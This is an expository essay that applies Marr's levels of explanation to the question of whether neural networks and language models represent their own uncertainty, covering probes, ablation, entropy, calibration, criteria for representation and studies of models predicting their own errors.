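# Levels of explanation for uncertainty representations in neural networks

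## Marr's three levels and the kinds of uncertainty in a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between those units, called weights, which training adjusts using examples. Many networks produce probabilities. For example, a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers also often report that a network "encodes" its uncertainty, meaning that some internal state tracks the chance of error.

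An uncertainty representation is an internal state that stands for how uncertain a system is and that later processing uses as such. Whether a network has one depends partly on what kind of description the researcher wants: the problem the network solves, the procedure it follows, or the parts that carry it out. The neuroscientist David Marr separated these three kinds of description in *Vision* (1982). The book is about sight, but he meant the scheme to apply to any machine that processes information, and his first example was a cash register.

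### The cash register

The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why its solution is the right one. A supermarket cash register adds, so it maps the pair (3, 4) to 7 whatever numerals it uses. To explain why it adds prices instead of multiplying them, Marr cited rules that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs zero. Marr matched these rules to the algebraic laws of addition and held that they define it. A computational-level claim is only as strong as its constraints, and these laws alone don't single out addition. A register that cubed the prices, summed the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all of them, but it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. The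 shopper's rule about piles excludes that register, because the same two items bought separately would cost $2.

The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem. The register might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, or it might use binary, where thirty-seven is 100101. Marr stressed that every representation makes some information explicit and leaves other information harder to recover. For example, Arabic numerals make powers of ten easy to spot, while binary does this for powers of two. Similarly, a network's state may contain enough information to work out a probability without holding that probability in a form that the next step can use.

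The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm's steps. A child adding on paper and the transistors in a cash register may follow the same algorithm with nothing physical in common.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. The eye's physical mechanism mainly explains the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, few people would accept an explanation that left out the two equally plausible shapes it could depict. Philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute how independent the levels are.

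### The training process and the trained model

Published work has applied Marr's levels both to the training process that sets a neural network's weights and to the trained model.

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies Marr's levels to machine learning systems, including DQN, which learned to play Atari games. DQN's computational level is the goal of choosing actions that maximise reward. Its algorithmic level is Q-learning, a rule for improving estimates of future reward one step at a time. Its implementational level is the software, including the network's architecture and its store of past experience. The paper uses these levels to clarify the common complaint that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. The complaint could concern the goal, which does not include recognising objects, or the type of network, which may handle objects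 poorly, and each problem would need a different fix.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that such an analysis leaves open what the finished network represents and which procedure it has learned. They argue that applying the levels to the finished network without further interpretation gives only trivial answers, namely that the representations are whatever vectors it contains and the algorithm is whatever calculation it runs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about the lowest level. Every network has a "straightforward explanation", the full trace of its computation on a given input. The trace amounts to a proof that this input gives this output, but it is long and unilluminating.

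*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to trained models. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text, and compares the model's behaviour with an ideal solution. This predicts some odd behaviour without looking inside the network. For example, a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. The paper reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

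| Level | Cash register | DQN's training process | A trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition, because of the shoppers' rules | Maximise reward | Predict the next piece of text |
| Algorithmic | Add digits from the right and carry | Q-learning | Learned representations and steps, which researchers must infer |
| Implementational | Gears or transistors | Architecture, optimiser, stored experience | Weights, units and layers |

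A claim that a model encodes its uncertainty belongs in the last column, which is also the least tidy. The column's top entry comes from the training process, and a model further trained as a chat assistant has been trained on other objectives too. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. The line between the computational and algorithmic levels can blur as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, share one solution even though their circuits differ. The paper places that solution at the computational level but calls it an algorithm.

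*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that using a particular formalism does not commit a researcher to a particular level of explanation. A researcher may describe a model's answers well with probability theory even if nothing inside the model works like a probability calculation.

### How a transformer produces probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design in full. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several "heads", and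 for each position, each head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors. The feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so every position carries a running total, the residual stream:

state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

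(The formula omits a normalising step that rescales the vector before each block.) The final state is therefore a sum of contributions from every earlier component. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from individual components. It also means that many layers can each add a little to the same quantity, without any single layer determining it.

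At the last position the model multiplies the final state by a matrix and obtains one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. Doubling every logit keeps the ranking but raises the top token's probability to 0.87. A component can therefore make the output look more or less certain without changing which token ranks first.

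The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

### Four ways to examine a network

Researchers who want to study more than a network's outputs look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They have four main methods.

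A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. To look for uncertainty, they might record the residual stream just before each of several thousand answers, label each recording by whether the answer was correct, and fit a linear classifier. If the classifier predicts errors on new questions, the activations carried information about those errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not show that the model itself uses this information. Davies and Khakzar discuss the risk that a sufficiently flexible probe memorises the labels, so that its results reveal more about the probe than about the network.

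Researchers ablate a component by removing its output, or replacing it with zero or an average, to see what changes. If a model's probabilities become much sharper without a certain attention head, that suggests the head helped keep them flat. Ferrando and colleagues describe two problems with this inference. Setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, and later components sometimes compensate for the loss, so removing a head that matters may have little effect.

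Patching copies activations from one run into another to see what information they carry. In the best-known example, which Zhang and colleagues retell, a model links the Space Needle to Seattle. The experimenters add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the prediction fails, then restore the original activations one layer and one position at a time to see which restorations bring back "Seattle". Feed-forward blocks in early layers mattered at the tokens that name the building, while attention blocks in later layers mattered at the final token. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from the methodological literature that a patching result is evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not a complete account of the model's algorithm.

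Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The vector is usually the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, as in *Negative Before Positive* (2026). For uncertainty, the conditions might be questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), steering allows precise control without retraining, but it depends on a good vector, and it is unclear how well the effect generalises to new cases.

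Probing detects the information in a signal, and the other three methods its effects. None of them settles what else a signal needs to count as a representation.

### Entropy, confidence and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A guaranteed outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

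Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct. It concerns only that answer, whereas entropy depends on the whole distribution. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.5 to its best answer and 0.5 to a single alternative, while another assigns 0.5 to its best answer and 0.05 to each of ten alternatives. If these probabilities are accurate, both models should be 50% confident, but the first distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and the second about 2.66 bits.

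A language model has at least two outputs that could be read as its confidence, and they need not agree. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a particular next piece of text. Stated confidence is the model's answer, in words or numbers, when a user asks how sure it is.

A system is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and a weak one by itself. A system that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

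Researchers use these words loosely. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as interchangeable, but defines uncertainty as the instability of a model's confidence over many trials.

### Chance, ignorance and wording

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The model can do no better than 50%, even with more training data or context. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it.

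One way to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance is to compare several networks trained on the same data. The entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average of their separate entropies plus a remainder that measures how much their predictions differ. If two networks both give heads a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction and each separate prediction have 1 bit of entropy, so the remainder is 0 and the uncertainty is all chance. If one network gives probability 1 to Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives probability 1 to Sydney, the averaged prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but each separate prediction has none. The remainder is then the whole bit, which indicates ignorance. When a single network gives 0.5 to each of two answers, those probabilities don't distinguish between the two cases.

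Even with several networks, the split between chance and ignorance depends on the researcher's choices. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, the variability in a coin toss counts as chance for a model that receives only the word "coin", but part of it counts as ignorance if the model also receives the coin's launch speed and spin.

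A language model may know an answer and still spread its probability over several correct ways of phrasing it, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes. That paper counts the spread as aleatoric because it comes from language rather than a gap in knowledge. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) instead distinguishes factual uncertainty, about whether the content is true, from semantic uncertainty, about possible meanings and continuations. It uses multiple-choice questions to keep the two apart. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) considers the standard division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty insufficient for language models and proposes four dimensions, one of which, the variation between sampled outputs, mixes chance and ignorance. Ambiguous questions can also have different correct answers, not just different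 wordings of one answer. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered correctly with Tbilisi or Atlanta.

Wording is the easiest of these to isolate with arithmetic. Ask a model for the capital of Australia, and suppose that it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Canberra" a probability of 0.5. The entropy over wordings is

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

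Both wordings give the same answer, so their probabilities add up to 1 for Canberra, and the entropy over answers is 0. The full bit of entropy comes from phrasing, and all of it is at the first token, where the model may begin with "Canberra" or "It". A researcher who measured entropy there and took it for doubt about geography would overestimate that doubt by one bit.

Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about the answer usually occur together. If a model gives "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" a probability of 0.4 each and "Sydney" 0.2, the entropy is about 1.52 bits over wordings and 0.72 bits over answers. The difference of 0.8 bits comes from phrasing. The most likely single string has a probability of 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the model gives to Canberra as an answer, so using that string's probability as the model's confidence would understate it. Low entropy over answers does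 not mean that the answer is true, since a model that put all its probability on wordings of "Sydney" would also have an entropy of 0 over answers.

In this calculation the researcher does the grouping. The softmax produces probabilities for tokens, and no step of it adds up the strings that mean Canberra. Whether anything inside the model corresponds to that sum is a further question, and the sentence "the model encodes its uncertainty" gives it a different sense at each level:

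- Computational level: answering such questions well calls for probabilities over answers, and the model's outputs approximate the right ones, so that answers to which it gives 0.8 in total are correct about 80% of the time.
- Algorithmic level: between question and answer, the model computes a quantity that stands for how unsure it is between Canberra and Sydney, and a later step uses that quantity, for instance to settle whether the reply opens with "I think".
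- Implementational level: identifiable weights, units or layers carry that quantity, for instance as a direction in the residual stream at the last token of the question, and altering them alters the later step.

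## When a signal that tracks uncertainty counts as a representation of it

The usual argument from a probe to a claim about representation has three steps:

1. A probe reads a network's activations and predicts which of its answers are correct, even on questions that the probe never met in training.
2. So the activations carry information about correctness.
3. So the network represents its own uncertainty.

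The move from 1 to 2 is sound. Write Z for the label "correct" or "incorrect" and h for the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label) can't fall below H(Z | h). As the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out, a low loss therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information. Suppose a network is right half the time, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and the probe's loss on new questions averages 0.6 bits. The activations then carry at least about 0.4 bits about correctness.

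The move from 2 to 3 needs another premise, that whatever carries information about uncertainty represents it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition that links representation to information, as when smoke carries information about fire. If carrying information were enough, a good probe would nearly settle whether a system represents its uncertainty. But a probe doesn't test whether the signal stands for the system's uncertainty, or whether later processing uses it that way.

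The gap is easy to miss because machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation", as Harding notes, and in that sense step 3 is trivially true. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes a relational sense, in which a model resembles or corresponds to its target, from a functional sense, in which a representation has identifiable effects on behaviour. Claims that a network encodes uncertainty need the functional sense.

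### Contrast and obscure topics

Take a network that reports the tilt of a striped pattern. Its estimates get worse when the contrast is low, and also when random noise covers the pixels. Suppose one unit inside it responds to contrast and to nothing else. With invented figures, four images might look like this:

| Image | Activity of the contrast unit | Uncertainty about tilt |
|---|---|---|
| High contrast, little noise | 1.0 | 2° |
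| High contrast, heavy noise | 1.0 | 4° |
| Low contrast, little noise | 0.5 | 4° |
| Low contrast, heavy noise | 0.5 | 8° |

The unit's activity correlates with the uncertainty at about −0.69, so a probe could predict errors from it. The correlation would be perfect in an experiment that varied only the contrast. Yet the unit measures a property of the picture rather than the uncertainty itself.

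Suppose a language model answers trivia questions well when they are about film stars and badly when they are about minor medieval saints. Its activations carry information about the topic, because it can't answer the questions without it. A probe trained on labels of right and wrong answers will learn to associate questions about saints with errors. That association is then in the probe's weights, and the model itself may have nothing that corresponds to it.

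This happens in practice, at least in part. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Seo and colleagues in which much of the accuracy of such probes came from superficial patterns in the questions. When Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues cut questions down to names and nouns, those words alone accounted for a substantial part of the predictive success on factual questions and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but not on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

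To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which test whether a probe can also solve a task that the activations don't encode, as the notes *Probes and Validity* explain. For the trivia model, a researcher could randomly label each topic "right" or "wrong" and train a second probe on those labels. If it did well on new questions about the same topics, the original probe could have succeeded just by memorising topics.

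*Conditional probing* (2021) measures what activations add to a baseline. Here, one probe would receive only the topic as input, and another would receive both the topic and the activations. If the first predicted errors with 72% accuracy and the second with 73%, the activations would add one percentage point.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't establish whether the network uses the signal, and a complex probe makes this more doubtful, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns. According to *Probes and Validity*, a readable signal may go unused because it is a side effect, appears too late to affect behaviour, or lies in a part of the activations that doesn't influence the output. Experiments on stated confidence have found a text position where confidence can be decoded but has no causal effect.

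### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Neuroscientists faced the contrast problem first. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, collect four criteria that their field applies to any claim that neural activity r represents a feature x:

- Sensitivity: changes in r are related to changes in x.
- Specificity with respect to another feature y: changes in r are related to changes in x even when the researcher controls for y.
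- Invariance to y: changes in r are not related to changes in y when the researcher controls for x.
- Functionality: r causes a behavioural response. For uncertainty, this could be a report of doubt, or a decision that gives less weight to less certain evidence.

The contrast unit passes the sensitivity test. It fails specificity with respect to contrast because its activity is 1.0 for both high-contrast images, although the uncertainty doubles from 2° to 4°. It also fails invariance because its activity is 1.0 for one image and 0.5 for another, although both leave an uncertainty of 4°.

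A unit that tracks contrast could still meet the functionality criterion, which requires a signal to affect behaviour that ought to depend on uncertainty. It would do so if a later layer gave a vaguer answer whenever the unit's activity was low. The network would then be using contrast as a rule of thumb, so evidence that a signal affects behaviour doesn't show what the signal represents.

The topic probe also fails on specificity, because its reading doesn't separate the questions about medieval saints that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. It fails on invariance because questions about a saint still get low scores when the model answers them reliably. The probe provides no evidence for or against functionality.

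Walker and colleagues treat the criteria as matters of degree. They state them as statistical relationships because many brain experiments are correlational, but they hold that a claim about representation is ultimately about the causal structure of information processing. The strictest test they discuss combines functionality with specificity. For this test, the researcher holds every feature of the input fixed and checks whether neural activity still predicts behaviour that depends on uncertainty.

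In a 2020 experiment on monkeys, activity in the visual cortex carried information about whether the monkey treated the image as uncertain, even among trials with the same contrast. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, object that the monkey's estimate of the contrast may vary between trials even when the contrast is the same. The neurons might carry that estimate, and a later region might compute the uncertainty from it. The test has no direct counterpart in most artificial networks because they compute the same activations every time they receive the same input, so researchers have to change the activations directly.

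### Source invariance and transfer to new tasks

Lippl and colleagues use the term "representational indeterminacy" for the contrast problem, in which the same activity could represent either uncertainty or something that causes it. Their aim is narrower than that of Walker and colleagues. They ask when a system represents uncertainty with probabilities rather than a cruder measure, and they define such representations by two properties.

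Source invariance requires a representation to encode uncertainty regardless of what caused it. Low contrast and heavy noise should produce the same state if they create equal uncertainty. One test is to train a decoder on one source of uncertainty and try it on another. In the table, a decoder trained only on the low-noise images would learn that an activity of 1.0 means 2° and 0.5 means 4°. On the high-noise images it would again give 2° and 4°, but the true values are 4° and 8°.

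The equivalent test for the trivia model would train the probe on famous and obscure topics, then apply it to questions that are hard for some other reason, such as ambiguous wording. A probe that had learned only topics would fail. Lippl and colleagues set no minimum number of sources of uncertainty, but testing more sources that have less in common makes a stronger case that the signal represents uncertainty. They also require feature specificity. For example, uncertainty about a car's speed should be separable from uncertainty about its distance, since otherwise the signal might just reflect general uncertainty.

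The second property, probabilistic transfer, is meant to distinguish probabilistic inference from heuristics. A system can respond sensibly to uncertainty by using a heuristic, such as leaning further towards its prior expectation when its measurement is poor. Any such heuristic is correct probabilistic inference under some set of assumptions, so behaviour on one task can't show which the system is using. Lippl and colleagues propose using the first task to infer what the system must be assuming if it is probabilistic, then using those assumptions to predict its behaviour on a second task.

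Suppose a system learns that a reward equals the square of some quantity, x², while the quantity is in plain view. Then it has to value the reward when x is uncertain, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Probability theory gives

E[x²] = mean² + (standard deviation)² = 9 + 4 = 13

A system that squares its best guess estimates the reward at 9. If a system estimates it at 13 without practice, and follows the formula at other levels of uncertainty, its behavior is hard to explain without probabilities. With enough training, the contrast network could learn a correction for each level of contrast, but it would have to relearn them for every new task.

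This is a demanding standard for a language model. A crude internal score that determines whether a reply begins with "I think" could fail the transfer test and still be a representation of uncertainty, though not a probabilistic one.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding adapts ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models. On her account, the pattern of activations that a system produces across a task represents a property if three criteria hold:

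- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

She intends these as building blocks for a theory and not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions. A successful probe establishes only Information.

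The test of Use is a form of ablation. The researcher changes the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leaves everything else in them as it was, and checks whether the system performs worse. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires that the change make every plausible probe less certain. A plausible probe has to be successful, and she suggests two further constraints, that it be linear and no larger than it needs to be.

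Leaving everything else unchanged is hard in both examples. If a researcher removes whatever the topic probe reads, the model may lose track of the topic and answer worse, which would look like evidence that it had been using its uncertainty. A better test would check that the model still tracks the topic after the change, and would measure something that ought to depend on uncertainty, such as how often the model hedges. The contrast unit holds no information about uncertainty that could be removed while preserving the contrast, so the network would behave as before and the unit would fail the test of Use.

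Misrepresentation is harder to identify for uncertainty than for a property such as part of speech. Harding counts a representation as incorrect when it leads later processing to treat an input as having a property the input lacks. A single wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show this, because a well-calibrated model gets about one in ten such answers wrong. Misrepresentation would be clearer if altering the model's internal state made it hedge on a question it reliably answers correctly.

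*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of this account. It argues that misrepresentation shouldn't be one of the criteria, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. For uncertainty, though, the tie to a task is useful, because a state might influence the confidence a model reports when asked but have no effect when the model simply answers. The model would then represent its uncertainty only for the task of reporting confidence.

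### The level of the evidence

Harding places representation at Marr's algorithmic level. She writes that if language models turned out to represent nothing, explanations of them could still describe how they manipulate vectors (the implementational level) or which outputs they give for which inputs (the computational level). All these criteria therefore test an algorithmic claim, but much of the evidence comes from the other two levels.

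| Criterion | Evidence | Level of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Information | Activations vary with uncertainty or with correctness | Implementational, judged against a computational standard |
| Specificity, invariance, source invariance | Activations on inputs matched for uncertainty or for its causes | Implementational, judged against a computational standard |
| Functionality, Use | Effects of activations on behaviour | Implementational if researchers intervene on the parts |
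| Misrepresentation | Later steps treat an input as having a property that it lacks | Algorithmic, usually through implementational interventions |
| Probabilistic transfer | Behaviour on a new task matches a prediction from probability theory | Computational |

The computational standard is a measure of how uncertain the system is or should be, such as the degrees in the table of images. Researchers have to calculate it from an analysis of the task or estimate it from errors. If that analysis is wrong, a network can fail a test of sensitivity even though it represents its uncertainty well.

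### Average uncertainty and single trials

A signal can follow uncertainty closely on average and still be a poor guide to it in individual cases. Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021) found this in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits*, which compares two ways of looking for uncertainty in the brain. In the correlational approach, researchers vary how informative a stimulus is and look for features of neural activity that vary with it. In Bayesian decoding, they apply Bayes' rule to the activity of a population of neurons to recover a posterior, the probability of each possible stimulus given the evidence. The width of the posterior gives the uncertainty.

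The comparison used a simulated barn owl, which locates a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. The simulation mixed a sound common to both ears with separate noise at each. Binaural correlation measures how much of the mixture is common:

BC = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Binaural correlation is 0.5 when signal and noise are equally strong. Earlier recordings from real owls had shown that the width of neurons' tuning curves (the range of locations to which each neuron responds) varied with this correlation, and the experimenters suggested that width might encode uncertainty.

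In the simulation, several features, including width, correlated with average uncertainty, but none accurately estimated uncertainty on single trials. Even at a fixed binaural correlation, each burst of random noise is different, and some make the location clearer than others. Decoding from the whole population recovered these differences.

The failure of the single features is more informative than the success of decoding, which partly reflects how the simulation was designed. Dehaene and colleagues had designed the simulated neurons so that a weighted sum of their activity would give the logarithm of the posterior. Decoding a posterior also doesn't show that an animal uses it. Lippl and colleagues warn that an ideal observer can treat any neural activity as evidence and compute a posterior from it, which would make every representation probabilistic.

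The topic probe has the same weakness as tuning width. It estimates how often the model is wrong about medieval saints, but the user wants to know whether the answer on the screen is wrong.

### Uncertainty at the decision or throughout

Even a signal that tracks uncertainty on single trials may concern only the final choice. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) distinguishes task-dependent systems, which represent uncertainty only about the variable that matters for the decision, from fully Bayesian ones. When someone looks for a bicycle at a crowded station in the evening, a task-dependent system represents uncertainty only about the bicycle's location. A fully Bayesian system also represents uncertainty about the colours in the dark, the half-hidden shapes and the remembered layout of the station, whether or not the decision requires it.

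Koblinger and colleagues also describe a third kind of system, which doesn't represent uncertainty. The best action depends only on what the searcher sees and remembers, so a network can in principle learn to go straight from observations to actions without computing any probabilities. Good behaviour under uncertainty is therefore evidence at the computational level and doesn't establish the algorithmic claim that the system represents uncertainty.

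Probabilities make a system more flexible. If a parked car blocks the way to the right, a system with probabilities for the bicycle's location can keep them and change only the value of turning right, whereas a system that maps observations directly to actions has to relearn the mapping. Probabilities also make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence, decide where to look next and learn from failed searches. Koblinger and colleagues nonetheless concluded that behavioural evidence for fully Bayesian representations in humans and other animals was insufficient.

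The distinction limits what a correctness probe can show. Suppose someone asks a language model which of two cathedrals is older. A probe might predict whether the answer is right without revealing whether the model has separate uncertainties about the two dates. To show that it does, researchers would have to look for uncertainty about things the question doesn't directly ask about, such as when each cathedral was built.

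### Whether the uncertainty is the model's own

Step 3 of the argument refers to the network's *own* uncertainty. If a question is hard for every model, a signal that predicts errors might reflect the question's difficulty and nothing particular to the model answering it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes comparing models, since a model with privileged access to its internal state should judge that state better than another model with the same external information. The paper applies this test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low, and a different model makes the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence. Researchers have since run similar comparisons for errors.

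In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the predictor was given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 78.2% on the same task. When the predictor was also given the answer, Qwen2.5-72B was better at predicting both models' success. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B having learned more of the correct answers.

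The tie at about 78% is weak evidence by itself. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected it to succeed would score about the same. Another of their experiments is better evidence that the skill is general. They trained one copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its predictions of those models' successes were on average 2.22 percentage points more accurate than those of eight copies each trained on one model's record.

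Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. The probes used either the target's activations at the end of the question or another model's activations on the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions covered factual knowledge and mathematics. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a question the target got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

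On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma-2-9B was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activations were also unusually good at predicting the other models' successes. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a signal that predicted one model's success predicted the other's almost as well.

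They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now gave better predictions. In a comparison that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the advantage in AUC on the trivia set TriviaQA ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. On Mintaka, another factual set, only one of the four models showed a statistically significant gain. There was no advantage in mathematics.

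These gains are small and start from a low base. The published figures imply that the probe on Gemma-2-9B's own activations had an AUC of about 0.53 on the disputed TriviaQA questions, against about 0.75 on the full set. The disputed questions also put the outside probe at a disadvantage, since whatever it had learned about the other model's success leads it to the wrong prediction. The result is evidence that the models' activations carry some information specific to each model, but it doesn't show that this information would help much in ordinary use.

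The advantage is near zero in the early layers and becomes reliably positive from about the tenth to the fifteenth, which fits an explanation based on memory. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage reflects whether each model succeeds in retrieving a fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which is available to any model.

Broader studies of self-prediction don't agree either. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though often only in simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. In each case, the other model did as well as the one predicting itself. That experiment concerned behaviour in general, not errors.

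A model without privileged access could still represent its uncertainty. A student may know that she is unsure of a sum, even if a classmate could have predicted this from the sum's difficulty. Privileged information does not amount to a representation either, because the model may never use it. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and suggest steering the model along the direction their probe found to see whether its answers become more or less accurate.

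## What the task requires a network to keep track of

Researchers can also start from the task, using a computational-level description to predict how a well-trained system will behave and work out which facts about the input affect the right answer. Ku and colleagues recommend starting there with language models because people wrote the training objective and understand it better than the network it produces. They compare the approach to studying bird flight, since all birds must obey the laws of aerodynamics but species differ in how they flap and soar. Similarly, a network that reliably gives the right answer must be sensitive to any quantity that answer depends on, but the computational-level description doesn't specify which steps or parts of the network make it sensitive.

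### Log loss and calibration

Language models first learn to predict text by minimising log loss. At each position, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits.

Suppose that a certain opening continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its expected loss is

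−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The expected loss is 1 bit at q = 0.5, about 0.88 bits at q = 0.7 and 1.10 bits at q = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the minimum is at q = 0.7. In general, the expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

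Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probability minimises its expected value. The distance between q and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") is not a proper loss. Its expected value here would be 0.7 − 0.4q, so the model would minimise it by setting q to 1, even though the true probability is 0.7.

A network that reached the lowest possible log loss would output the true conditional probabilities, so it would be calibrated. Real networks fall short of that, and even one that reaches the lowest loss it can may be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. In its example, cases of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and cases of class 1 between −1 and 3. Where the classes overlap, the true probability of class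 1 is 0.5. But the fitted curve rises steadily across the overlap, so the cases to which it gives 0.6 belong to class 1 only half the time. Logistic regression could also produce a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

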